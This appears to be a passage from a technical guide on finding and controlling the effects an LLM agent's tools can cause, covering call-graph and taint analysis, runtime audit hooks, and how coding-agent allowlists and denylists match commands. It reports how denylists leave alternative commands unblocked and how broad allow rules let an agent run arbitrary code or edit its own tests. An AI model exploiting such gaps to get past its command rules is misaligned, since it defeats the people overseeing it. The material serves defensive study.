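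Listing every path takes much more computation. Suppose a program has a chain of 20 functions, each of which calls two helpers, and both helpers call the next function in the chain. The program has about 60 functions but more than a million paths, because the number of paths doubles at each of the 20 stages. The pseudocode avoids this by recording only how it first reached each function, which gives one shortest path per site. That path is enough to show that a tool can reach an effect, but not that a check covers every path.

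*reachscan* limits its search to eight calls from an entry point, so it can miss an effect at the end of a longer chain. A search that never visits a function twice always finishes, even without such a limit.

Parsing the code and building the graph usually take longer than searching it, but the total time is still short. On a large server, Wang and colleagues needed a median of about 14 seconds per project, and less than three minutes for 95% of projects.

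### Tracing values and recording checks

A path shows that a tool can trigger an effectful call, but not whether the model can choose what the call does. Taint analysis checks this by marking the values that the model can influence, following them through assignments and function calls, and reporting whether any of them reach the call's arguments. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) illustrates the difference with three tools that run the same kind of command and get the same result from a path search. The first tool passes its argument straight to the command, the second replaces the argument with a constant, and the third passes the argument on but also has an allowlist.

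An effect site with no marked values still belongs in the inventory, because the model can control how often the effect happens. For example, if a tool always sends the same alert to the same address, the model can send that alert a thousand times.

For a tool function, marking starts at the parameters, since the harness fills them from the model's request. Other programs skip tool requests and use the model's reply directly, for example by running code that it wrote. In those programs, marking has to start at the call to the model. He et al. list 97 such calls, of which 49 belong to model providers and 48 to libraries that sit between a program and the providers. Developers often wrap these calls in their own functions, so the analyser also prompts a language model with the surrounding code to determine whether the function returns model output.

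*Sightline* (2026) observes that no code describes what happens inside a model call, which leaves a gap in the trace. If the support agent's conversation contains a customer's home address and the model then writes an email, an analyser cannot tell from the code whether the email contains the address. It can stop tracing at the model call, but then it misses every flow that passes through the model. Or it can assume that the output depends on every input, but then it marks a lot of data that the model never used, a problem known as label creep.

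The second assumption is safe for deciding whether the model can influence a refund, and it adds few false alarms there, because every argument in a tool request comes from the model anyway. It is much less useful for deciding whether private data can leave the shop, because once an address has entered the conversation, the analyser would report every later email as a possible leak.

Analysers also differ in how far they follow a value. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that traces values only within a single function, so it can't follow an argument that a tool passes to a helper. Cui's analysis is similarly local. By contrast, He et al. build on Pysa, an existing analyser that follows values from one function into another.

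The last step is to record checks, and methods vary here too. When Agent Audit recognises a standard safety function, such as one that quotes text before it is passed to a shell, it cuts the finding's confidence to a fifth. Cui records a possible guard, which means only that some defensive code is visible. In the method by He and colleagues, a language model reads each function on the path and judges whether the check works. Some checks are not function calls. In the research agent example, a setting on the email tool requires a person's approval, and Wang and colleagues had to write a rule to recognise it.

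Where a check runs and which arguments it covers matter as much as whether it exists. The gate in `send_email` runs too late for site 4, and it doesn't check the body of the email.

### The search applied to the support agent

With the five-call catalogue and the three tools as entry points, the search gives these results:

| Effect site | Result | Model-influenced values | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
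| 1. payment | reachable from `issue_refund` | order, amount | gate, before the payment |
| 2. email | reachable from `send_email` | recipient, body | gate, before the email |
| 3. metrics request | reachable from `look_up_order` | order | none |
| 4. new process | reachable from `send_email` | order | gate, but after the process starts |
| 5. retried payment | no path found | none found | none |
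| 6. plugin import | unresolved | none found | none |

The first four rows match the inventory that somebody compiled by reading the code, except at site 2, where the inventory also lists the order on the attached receipt. The order number goes to `make_pdf`, which writes a file, and `mailer.send` then attaches that file under a fixed name. The analyser does not connect the order number to the attachment because the trace ends where the value leaves the Python program.

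Row 5 is the most misleading because the only payment without a check appears to need no attention. Only the retry queue connects `issue_refund` to `nightly_retry`. Neither function calls the other, so the call graph contains no path between them. *reachscan* labels such findings `unreachable`. By default, it returns an error only for reachable findings it rates as high risk, so an unchecked payment like this one would not fail a build.

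The developer can correct this by adding `nightly_retry` to the entry points and marking everything that comes out of the queue as model-influenced. The analysis then shows that the timer can reach site 5 without a check, and that the model can influence the order and the amount. The same correction applies wherever one part of a program stores something for another part to use. Wang and colleagues automate it for memory that agents share. If one agent writes to a store and another reads from it, their graph includes a path through the store. The support agent's queue is an ordinary list inside the program, so an analyser that follows global variables could find the link without the developer's help. If the shop moved the queue to a database, somebody would probably have to declare the link.

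At site 6, the code does not name the plugins, so the graph has no edges for anything they do, even if one of them calls `payments.refund` directly. The shop can add the currently configured plugins' files to the search, but the result holds only until somebody edits the configuration. Dynamic code like this is one of the main sources of missed edges.

### Deciding what to review first

On real programs, the search returns far more than six results. Cui ran the analyser AgentSecGraph on 67 open-source agent repositories with 37,542 source files. In 65 of the repositories, it found a total of 23,866 candidate operations, including commands, file access, network requests and database operations. The run took 50.8 minutes on a laptop. For 41.15% of the candidates, the analyser found evidence that an outside or agent-supplied value could influence the operation, and for 12.88% it found a possible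 guard. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

That is about 356 candidates per repository. At ten minutes each, a reviewer would need roughly two years of working days to check the full set. Keeping only the candidates with evidence of influence and no visible guard would still leave at least 6,746, or about 100 per repository.

Discarding the rest would also be risky. The analyser traces values locally, and less thoroughly in JavaScript and TypeScript than in Python, so it may have missed many influenced operations. It found evidence of influence for 84.14% of file writes but only 1.87% of browser operations. Cui warns that these rates describe the analyser and the sample, not differences in danger.

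Cui separately reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was pending disclosure. The other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from counting as vulnerabilities under the conditions tested. The 22 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common vulnerabilities are among such behaviours. They do show that a real path from an agent to a powerful operation often turns out to be acceptable when someone examines the protections and limits around it.

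A reviewer saves time if the first report includes the checks that guard each operation. Of nine further cases that Cui examined, five had a guard. A bare list of operations showed none of these guards, while the full record showed all five. It also makes sense to start with the operations that could do the most harm, such as payments and deletions, because an analyser's confidence that a value reaches an operation is unrelated to the potential harm. Guarded operations should stay in the inventory after review, since a later change could remove the guard.

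A language model can do some of the reviewing. He and colleagues analysed 4,772 repositories and measured what each stage of their method contributed. Tracing alone produced 218 candidates, of which 79 were genuine. Recognising developers' own wrappers around model calls raised these numbers to 263 and 95. A language model then reviewed the candidates and kept 114, of which 78 were genuine, which raised the share of genuine ones from 36% to 68%. But the review appears to have removed 17 genuine findings. The paper reports only four wrong rejections, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 95 to 78.

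The remaining false reports came from functions that only resembled calls to a model, process launches that were harmless because they did not go through a shell, and paths with a check that took effect only when the program ran. The method found 27 of the 35 known flaws in a separate set.

Programs in which an analyser reports no risk also need some attention. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 agents that had access to powerful operations but no reported risk. Their analyser had missed a risk in nine of them, usually because of custom wrappers or tools that the program attached while running.

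### Benchmark scores and running agents

Two evaluations of Agent Audit show that a scanner's score depends heavily on what its test measures. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 22 samples, some of which reproduced published vulnerabilities, and marked 42 flaws in them. Agent Audit, their scanner, found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep and Bandit, which are general-purpose code scanners, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms.

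Much of that gap has little to do with following calls. Of the 42 flaws, 10 were in MCP configuration files, which the general-purpose scanners do not interpret, and 12 were exposed credentials. The scanner's developers also designed the benchmark and chose every sample in it because it contained a flaw.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tried the same scanner on two complete applications and counted only the findings they could validate. The scanner found no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, an application for building agents. It found three in Aider, a coding agent, along with many false positives. Some findings were wrong for practical purposes, such as dummy keys in test files reported as exposed credentials. The researchers' own system, which runs the agent to test each suspected path, found 11 validated vulnerabilities in Langflow and 8 in Aider. They have an interest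 in their system doing well, and two applications are a small sample.

The two results are compatible because the benchmark tests whether a scanner recognises a flawed piece of code, while the second evaluation also requires that somebody can trigger the flaw in a working agent despite the agent's defences. That extra requirement is too strict for an inventory. The program can still produce an effect at a site that nobody can currently exploit, and the shop may want to restrict it anyway.

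Lv and colleagues also tested AgentFuzz, a tool that finds call chains and then sends an agent messages designed to make it follow them. In Aider, it found 171 chains leading to 44 effectful calls. Lv and colleagues removed chains outside the agent's normal work, such as those in maintenance scripts, and chains that gave an attacker no meaningful opening. They then had AgentFuzz generate 30 messages, none of which reached an effectful call. As with Anderson's break-in teams, this failure doesn't show whether the remaining chains are impossible to follow or the messages were the wrong ones.

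## What code search misses and what runtime observation adds

The code search found no path to the support agent's nightly refund, although the program can issue it. A better analyser might have found the path, but no analyser can give the right answer for every program.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose somebody claims to have written `can_refund`, a procedure that reads any program and always answers correctly whether the program can pay a refund. Anyone could then use it to settle a different question. Take any calculation that has no side effects, call it `task`, and put a refund after it:

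```python
def test_program():
    task()
    payments.refund("A-1042", 40)
```

This program pays the refund only if `task` finishes. A correct `can_refund` would therefore reveal whether `task` ever finishes, and it would do so for any calculation at all. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what programs do, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. (A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a procedure could try every possible state, but there are far too many.)

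Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is exact for all programs, but not one that sometimes answers "perhaps". A sound analysis misses no behaviour of the kind it looks for, so it reports that an effect cannot happen only when it has a proof, and otherwise reports that the effect might happen. For `test_program`, it could assume that `task` may finish and report a possible refund, which is a false alarm if `task` actually runs forever. But the same analysis can easily prove that many programs never pay a refund, such as those with no effectful calls and no way to load more code.

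### Features that analysers leave out on purpose

Few analysers in everyday use are sound. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of deliberately made some unsound choices. Such a tool considers every possibility for ordinary language features, such as both branches of an `if` statement, but ignores some possibilities for a few difficult features.

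Livshits and colleagues' main example is `eval`, a function that runs a string as code. If an analyser can't determine the string, the sound choice is to assume that it could do anything. After a few such assumptions, almost any function seems able to cause almost any effect, and the results may grow so large that the analysis never finishes. A practical analyser may therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the string in advance. Livshits and colleagues call such tools "soundy".

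The sound choice is more practical when something limits what the unknown code can do. *A Hybrid Information Flow Analysis Framework for Android Hybrid Apps* (2026) analyses phone apps that pass strings of JavaScript to a built-in browser. When the analysis can't determine a string, it assumes that the script might make any call the app has made available to scripts. It therefore misses none of those calls, but it can't tell which ones the script makes. A plugin at site 6 has no such limit, so the equivalent assumption there is "any", as the inventory records.

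Livshits and colleagues argued that many uses of analysis, including code editors and general bug finders, can tolerate gaps. Gaps matter more in an inventory, because a team may decide that an effect needs no rule if the analyser finds no path to it. Livshits and colleagues also asked researchers to explain what their tools leave out and to compare the tools' results with what programs do when they run.

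### Where the paths go missing

A path breaks when the code doesn't state plainly which function runs next. This often happens with dynamic dispatch, where the program chooses a function while it runs:

```python
replies = {"refund": pay_back, "apology": send_note}
replies["refund"](order)
```

A person can see that the second line calls `pay_back`, but an analyser has to track what the dictionary contains. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) reports that two versions of Joern, an open-source analyser, both missed a call of this form. JavaScript programs often look up functions by names they compute as they run. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, 2022) found that such lookups were the most common cause of missed call-graph edges in a set of web applications.

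Python also runs some functions without any visible call:

```python
with CustomerNotice(order):    # may send a message at the end
    close(order)
```

When the `with` block ends, Python calls `CustomerNotice`'s `__exit__` method, which could send an email. Reading an object's attribute can also run code. Joern missed both kinds of call in the same tests. *CPyGraph* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes an analyser that reads bytecode, the lower-level instructions Python translates a program into. Bytecode explicitly includes the operations that trigger these hidden calls.

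With reflection, a program looks up its own functions by name:

```python
action = getattr(payments, settings["complaint_action"])
action(order_id, amount)
```

If the setting is `refund`, these lines pay a refund. An analyser might resolve the name if it were in the code, but it is in a settings file. An evaluated string goes further, because the file then contains the code itself:

```python
discount = eval(settings["discount_rule"])    # e.g. "total * 0.1"
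```

The shop expects arithmetic in that setting, but Python will evaluate any expression there. Site 6 likewise executes whole plugin files.

Sometimes the analyser can see the function but not its caller, because the program has handed the function to a framework as a callback:

```python
scheduler.daily("02:00", nightly_retry)
```

The scheduling library calls `nightly_retry` at 2 a.m., so an analyser that leaves out library code finds no call to it. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski found a less obvious case in a login package, where a framework calls certain methods when other code reads a setting that has no value yet.

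A path can also leave the Python code altogether:

```python
fastpay.settle(order_id)                        # compiled from C
subprocess.run(["make_pdf", order_id])          # another program
db.execute("CALL close_order(%s)", [order_id])  # code in the database
requests.post(WAREHOUSE_URL, json=order)        # another computer
```

A Python analyser can find each of these calls but can't follow them further. The first is to a native extension, and analysing that requires a tool for C. The second is site 4, where the search stops at the start of `make_pdf`. The third runs `close_order`, a stored procedure (a routine kept in the database), which might add a row that another program later turns into an email. The last calls the warehouse service, which might ship a replacement kettle. The inventory should list all four as effects and record where to find the code that runs next.

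Data may also be the only link between two functions, as with the retry queue at site 5. Such a link is harder to notice when one program writes a file or database table and a program in another repository reads it.

### How much analysers miss

Researchers usually report a call graph's recall, the share of real calls it contains, and its precision, the share of its edges that are real calls. Calculating either requires a reference list of real calls, and the choice of list has a large effect on the result.

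*An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph* (2024) gives the usual figures for PyCG, a research tool that analyses Python code. PyCG's developers compiled reference call graphs by hand. *DyPyBench* (2024) compares PyCG's output with the calls that occurred while the tests of 39 Python projects ran. Chen and Li built a benchmark of 201 packages with known answers. In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues ran short programs taken from real repositories, recorded the calls, and asked ten language models to predict them from the source code. In *Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (2024), Laursen, Xu and Møller tested a JavaScript analyser with and without hints from an approximate execution of the code.

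| Analyser | Language | Reference | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCG | Python | graphs compiled by hand | about 69.9% | 99.2% |
| PyCG | Python | calls observed in 39 projects | 49% | not reported |
| CPyGraph | Python | its developers' benchmark | 100% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of ten models | Python | calls observed in 769 short programs | 85.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | JavaScript | calls observed in 649 short programs | 72.6% | 58.5% |
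| Laursen and colleagues, without hints | JavaScript | calls observed in 36 projects | 75.9% | not reported |
| Laursen and colleagues, with hints | JavaScript | calls observed in 36 projects | 88.1% | negligibly lower |

The 49% figure overstates the problem. Of the called functions that PyCG missed, 59% were methods of Python's built-in types, such as the one that trims spaces from a string, and these rarely matter for an inventory. Roughly another 12% of the mismatches arose because the two tools named the same function differently.

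CPyGraph, however, achieved its perfect recall on test cases that its developers wrote. On PyCG's separate set of 112 small programs, it missed no edge in 103 of them, the same number as PyCG. To measure the language models' precision, Li and colleagues ran each program on one set of inputs and counted a predicted call as wrong if that run didn't make it. Some of the calls counted as wrong are in branches that the run didn't take, and an inventory should include them.

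One missing edge can remove many functions from a call graph, and recall doesn't show how many. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski studied this in asciinema, a program that records terminal sessions. Joern's graph reached only 11 of its 134 functions from the entry points, but when the researchers ran the program, 113 of the other 123 executed. In Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, 19 of the 24 functions that were unreachable in the graph executed. Four missing edges accounted for 50 of the 113 functions in asciinema. Most of that loss came from the place where the program picks a class for each command and calls it later, because everything below that call disappeared from the graph.

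These rates are not typical of Python programs, because the researchers chose two programs in which Joern disagreed with a graph compiled by hand. The hand-compiled graphs had gaps too. The one for Sublist3r lacked 21 of the 87 observed direct calls, which is a reason to distrust recall figures based on such graphs.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried to flag an analyser's doubtful negatives with a rule that changes "not reachable" to "unknown" when a function has a private or special name, few known connections or a similar warning sign. The rule corrected 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five wrong verdicts that concerned security findings. The missing edges were often several calls above the function, where the rule didn't look. It is safer to record every "not reachable" result as "no path found" and not to treat it as proof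 that the function is unreachable.

### Repairing the graph with a language model

CodeQL, GitHub's code analyser, leaves many JavaScript calls unresolved because it deliberately uses a simple method to build its call graph. Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection*, counted 2.85 million call sites in 938 packages. CodeQL could not confidently identify the function being called at 59.7% of them. The share falls to 49.9% without the calls covered by CodeQL's built-in rules for how data passes through them.

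SemTaint asks a language model to fill in the missing call-graph edges that matter. One agent reads the package and proposes where untrusted data enters and which operations are dangerous. CodeQL then traces data forward from the entry points and backward from the dangerous operations until it meets unresolved calls. A second agent reads the code around each of these calls, works out which function the call reaches and adds the edge. The new edges may expose further unresolved calls, so the process repeats. A third agent checks whether library calls on the reported paths make the data safe.

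The 162 packages in the main test contained 94,909 unresolved calls, but this selection kept only the 10,184 that were on a possible path. Without using a model, SemTaint identified 4,989 of those as library calls, which left 5,195 for the second agent.

SemTaint found 106 of 162 known vulnerabilities that CodeQL had missed in the test set, plus nine more in a smaller set used for tuning. For 84 of these 115, telling CodeQL about more entry points and dangerous operations was enough. Of the other 31, a few needed only repaired edges in the graph, and the rest needed both kinds of change.

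Ghebremichael and colleagues did not count false alarms in the main test. In a separate trial on ten popular packages, 13 of 34 alerts pointed to real vulnerabilities. Another ten flagged real paths where the code had already made the data safe, and the remaining 11 flagged intended behavior. An inventory would include all 34 paths, so SemTaint's approach may suit inventories better than this score suggests. It still can't prove that a path is absent, because the second agent leaves out edges for uncertain calls.

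### Watching the program run

Another way to find missing paths is to run the program and record its effects. Dower (2018), in *PEP 578*, proposed a feature called audit hooks, which Python has had since version 3.8. A hook is a function that Python calls whenever the program is about to do certain things, such as open a file, start a process, connect to a network address or execute newly loaded code. The shop could install one before the support agent loads its plugins:

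```python
WATCHED = {"exec", "subprocess.Popen", "socket.connect"}
log = []

def record(event, args):
    if event in WATCHED:
        stack = traceback.walk_stack(sys._getframe())
        callers = [frame.f_code.co_name for frame, _ in stack]
        log.append((event, args, callers))

sys.addaudithook(record)
```

Each log entry contains the event, its details and the chain of Python functions that led to it. When Python loads a plugin from a source file, it executes the plugin's code, so the log identifies files that a search of the agent's own code could not have found. Python's *Audit events table* lists the events for the standard interpreter and notes that other versions may differ.

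A hook doesn't record every effect. Compiled code can open a connection without triggering the hook, and the hook can't record what a separate program such as `make_pdf` does once it starts. Even an ordinary refund may leave no new entry if the payment library reuses an open connection.

A system-call trace covers some of these gaps. On Linux, `strace` can record the requests that a process and all its children make to the operating system, including those from compiled code. But the trace shows only a connection to an address, whereas the hook would also show that `issue_refund` caused it. Dower calls this problem limited context. Monitoring at the operating-system level may show that a program has started listening on a network port, but not which steps led to it.

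The records differ most clearly in what they would show about the support agent:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Audit hook | plugins loaded, processes started and connections opened, with the Python functions responsible | the actions of `make_pdf` and of compiled libraries |
| System-call trace | files, processes and connections, including those of `make_pdf` | the Python function responsible and the meaning of an encrypted request |
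| Network log | addresses, times and amounts of data | local file changes and usually the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Payment company's records | every refund, with its order and amount | the code that requested it |

All four help with discovery even if none of them blocks anything. A hook can stop an operation by raising an error, but Dower intended hooks mainly for logging and noted that all past attempts to build a sandbox inside Python had failed.

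Recording an effect at runtime proves that a path to it exists, at least under the conditions of that run, but not seeing an effect doesn't show that untested inputs can't cause it. asciinema's own integration script executed 86 of the functions that Joern had judged unreachable. Extra scenarios, such as pressing the pause key during a recording with notifications switched on, raised the total to 113. Three of the five security findings that Joern had wrongly dismissed were in functions that only these extra scenarios executed.

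The support agent has the same problem. If the payment service never fails during testing, the retry queue stays empty and site 5 never makes a payment. Watching live traffic would show only what the model has requested so far. Tests can cover more by calling the tool functions directly with chosen arguments. They can use a stand-in for the payment company so that no real money moves.

### Comparing the two records

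The developer now has a list of effects that the search predicted and a list of effects that occurred. If each entry names a function and an effect site, two subtractions show where they disagree:

```python
for effect in observed - predicted:
    print(effect, "occurred, but the search found no path")
for effect in predicted - observed:
    print(effect, "has a path, but no test has triggered it")
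```

The names have to match first. The naming differences in DyPyBench would have appeared here as effects that one record lacked.

Every genuine entry in the first group reveals a gap in the analysis. Suppose a test makes the stand-in payment service fail once, calls `issue_refund`, and then runs the nightly job. The hook records a connection with `nightly_retry` among the callers, and site 5 appears in the output. The developer adds the timer as an entry point and searches again. The recorded callers won't include `issue_refund`, because that function returned before the job began. The shop could connect the retry to the refund call automatically by storing the `id` of the original tool request with each queue entry.

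The same runs can fill in the inventory's unknown cells. The log lists the plugins that site 6 loaded, so the developer can add their files to the search. A system-call trace might show that `make_pdf` writes the receipt and also connects to a web address, perhaps to download the shop's logo. The developer would then add a row for this new effect.

The second group is a list of tests to write. This list can be long: in DyPyBench, the static graphs of the 39 projects had 60,565 edges, but the tests exercised only 6,306 in total. On a large program, the shop should again start with the most harmful effects. If a new test triggers the effect, the developer can mark the path as confirmed. Otherwise the path stays in the inventory, because the test may have used the wrong input.

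When many effects are missing from the static record, it helps to look for a shared cause before adding edges one by one. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* describes CGRizz, a system that does this for Java analysers. For each call that occurred at runtime but is missing from the call graph, CGRizz uses a language model to propose which feature of the program the analyser failed to handle and where in the analyser's code the failure happened. For instance, one analyser could follow a class name written directly in a reflective call but not one held in a variable. CGRizz accepts an explanation only if it can detect the pattern in the running program, reproduce the missed call in a small test, and trigger a warning at the suspected place in the analyser.

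Of 1,459 missed calls, CGRizz confirmed causes for 151 in this way and matched another 1,227 to them. The warnings remain in the analyser, so it can flag likely gaps in a new program without running it. In tests on programs new to CGRizz, the warnings flagged 74% to 92% of the gaps.

A developer can also rewrite the code so that the analyser can follow it. A coding agent guided by CGRizz's reports removed the cause of 30 of 47 missed calls without breaking the programs. The shop could do this at site 6 by replacing the configured list with ordinary import statements. The search could then follow each plugin's Python code, and adding a plugin would require changing code that the inventory check reads.

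## Allowlists and denylists for tools and commands

Once the shop has an inventory, it has to decide which effects to permit and write the decision as rules that a program can apply to each request. Allowlists and denylists are both sets of such rules. A rule is a predicate, meaning a test that is either true or false of a given request. It might test the name of a tool, the name of a command or the arguments that follow. The two lists use the results in opposite ways:

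- An allowlist permits a request if at least one of its rules is true of it.
- A denylist permits a request if none of its rules is true of it.

A request that nobody anticipated matches no rule, so an allowlist refuses it and a denylist permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies here. If the shop adds a fourth tool, `cancel_order`, and forgets to update its allowlist, the tool fails the first time a customer wants to cancel. With a denylist, the shop might not notice the omission until the agent cancels the wrong order.

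That argument covers only missing rules, but either list can also contain a rule that is too broad. People complain when a deny rule is too broad because it blocks useful work. An overly broad allow rule permits harmful requests without prompting complaints, just as a missing deny rule does.

### Three lists and their order

Most coding agents use both lists and add a third outcome. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the usual arrangement. The harness refuses any command that matches the denylist, runs any other command that matches the allowlist, and refers the rest to an evaluator, which is usually the user but can be another language model:

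```python
def decide(request):
    if any(rule(request) for rule in deny):
        return "refuse"
    if any(rule(request) for rule in allow):
        return "run"
    return "ask"
```

Because the denylist comes first, a broad allow rule can't override a refusal. Products differ in whether they also let people write explicit ask rules and whether they give priority to the order of the rules. The table compares four products, based on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Rules* for Codex, *Permissions* for the open-source agent OpenCode, and Docker's documentation for its own agent software. The examples use git, a program that tracks versions of code. `git status` displays information, and `git push` sends code to a server.

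| Agent | Which matching rule wins | Rules: ask about all git commands, then allow `git status` | Rules: allow all git commands, then refuse `git push` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | deny, then ask, then allow | asks about `git status` | refuses `git push` |
| Codex | the most restrictive | asks about `git status` | refuses `git push` |
| OpenCode | the last one in the file | runs `git status` | refuses `git push` |
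| Docker's agent | deny, then allow, then ask | runs `git status` | refuses `git push` |

Swapping the two rules in each OpenCode example would make the agent ask before running `git status` and run `git push`. In Claude Code, neither a rule's position in the file nor its specificity matters, so a user can't deny all of a program's commands and then allow one of them.

The same word can also grant different things. An allow rule in Codex lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a single rule removes two protections. (OpenAI describes the feature as experimental.)

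Every OpenCode agent starts with a base policy whose first rule allows every action on every resource. The other base rules only require the agent to ask the user before reading certain files that often hold secrets. OpenCode also asks the user when no rule matches a request, but this never happens under the base policy because the first rule matches every request. A team that adds a few deny rules to this base is therefore relying on a denylist.

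### How the rules match a command

In Claude Code, a rule for shell commands is a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text. `Bash(git log *)` covers only `git log` commands, while `Bash(git *)` covers every `git` command. `Bash(ls *)` covers the file-listing command `ls`, but `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also covers `lsof`, an unrelated program.

Codex splits the command into words and compares the first few with a prefix. The author of a rule can attach examples, which Codex checks when it loads the file:

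```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
```

The examples catch a rule that doesn't do what its author meant. They can't reveal a command that the author never thought of.

One line of shell input can contain several commands, so a harness that checked only the first could run a destructive command that follows a harmless one. Claude Code splits the line into separate commands and runs it without a prompt only if every command qualifies. A deny rule applies if any of them matches. Codex splits simple lines in the same way. If a line uses more advanced shell features, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as one command, so an allow rule for one part doesn't approve the rest. OpenCode returns an error when its scanner can't safely analyse a command.

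If an allow rule fails to match a command it was meant to cover, the user usually just gets a prompt, but if a deny rule fails to match, the command may run. Claude Code therefore makes deny rules match more widely than allow rules in several places. For example, a deny rule can use a wildcard to cover the tools of every MCP server at once, but an allow rule can use one only after naming a particular server. A deny rule also still applies if the command begins by setting an environment variable, while an allow rule applies only if the variable is on a short list that Anthropic considers safe.

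### What a command looks like and what it does

All of these methods compare the wording of a command with a pattern, but the harm depends on what the command does. Many commands can delete a file, and a single command may be able to delete, copy and overwrite files. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

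A command's wording sometimes reveals almost nothing about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a project's setup script. The command looks routine, but its effects depend on the code in the script. The harness can't predict those effects for every script, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for doing so.

Chen and Lin measured how much this weakness matters in practice. They collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from the settings files of public projects on GitHub. Of these lists, 1,000 were for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. The Claude Code lists were a random sample from more than 24,000 projects.

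The study covered seven file operations on a standard installation of Debian, a version of Linux: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, changing its permissions, and changing its owner or group. Chen and Lin confirmed that a command could perform an operation by running the command in a sandbox and looking for the effect. To test reading, they put a marker in a file and checked whether the marker appeared in the command's output.

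A list counted as targeting an operation if it refused at least one command that performed it. To block the operation fully, the list had to refuse every command on the machine that could perform it. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that targeted it failed to refuse some other command that could perform it. One project had six rules to stop common commands from displaying files of environment variables, which often contain passwords, but other standard commands could still display those files.

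The failure rates were above 44% in every group when Chen and Lin grouped the projects by popularity, and above 46% when they grouped them by agent. The most popular projects had the lowest rates for four of the seven operations, but that group contained only 11 projects.

Fixing a list by adding the missing commands would often take a lot of work:

| Operation | Average number of commands to add |
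|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 |
| Create a file | 98 |
| Write to a file | 97 |
| Delete a file | 54 |
| Copy a file | 39 |
| Change the owner or group | 11 |
| Change permissions | 3 |

Adding 217 commands to a denylist is much harder than adding three, and the list might need more whenever somebody installs a new program. Many of these commands also have legitimate uses, so a complete denylist for reading files would block much ordinary work. An allowlist of the commands a project needs might well be shorter.

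Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. The first was that list authors don't know about obscure commands. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, although the paper is inconsistent on whether this held for deletion.

The second explanation was that list authors deliberately leave out multi-purpose commands because they need them for other work. A typical command that could perform several of the seven operations was missed by 664 lists, compared with 281 for a command that could perform only one. Chen and Lin take this as support, but it is weak evidence, because a command that can do more has more lists that could miss it, even if nobody left it out on purpose. The comparison also covered only 144 commands, which is hard to reconcile with the 217 additions needed for reading alone.

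The third explanation was that list authors overlook what a command can do because its apparent purpose hides it. Chen and Lin rejected this after checking short help pages that list each command's common uses. When the page mentioned an operation, 40.1% of the commands were gaps in the lists, compared with 5.7% when it didn't. This suggests that the help pages document many of the gaps. It doesn't establish that they document most of them, because the second group could be large enough to contain more gaps despite its lower rate.

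The headline figures need some qualifications. Chen and Lin inferred from the rules what each author wanted to block, without asking anyone, so a team that meant only to stop the most common deletion command would count as having failed to block deletion. A single gap also counts as failure, so a list that misses one obscure command scores the same as one that misses 200. The study excluded network effects because testing them would have required simulated servers, so it can't show how well denylists prevent uploads. But the search for commands may have missed some, in which case the true failure rates are higher.

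The study also assumes an attacker who knows the list and can control which commands the agent proposes. An agent that makes a mistake on its own will probably use a common command, which is the kind these lists do refuse.

### What an allow rule brings with it

An allowlist blocks unlisted commands, but each entry permits everything the listed program can do. If a rule allows any command beginning with `python`, the agent can run any Python program, including one it has just written. The same applies to any program designed to start other programs. Permission to run a project's tests can also let a coding agent run its own code, because it can usually edit the tests.

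Rules like these are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which it describes as essentially equivalent. It is unclear whether these two percentages are of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all active users, almost everyone with a rule had one that allowed practically anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

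Allowlists also grow when users approve commands. When Claude Code prompts for approval of a command, the user can approve it and choose not to be asked again, which saves a rule for future sessions in the same repository. Approving a line with several commands can save up to five rules. Codex writes approved commands to the user's rules file and may suggest a prefix to allow. In OpenCode, "allow always" saves a pattern supplied by the tool, which for some tools is a single asterisk. Approving `git status --short`, for instance, may save a rule for every later `git status` command.

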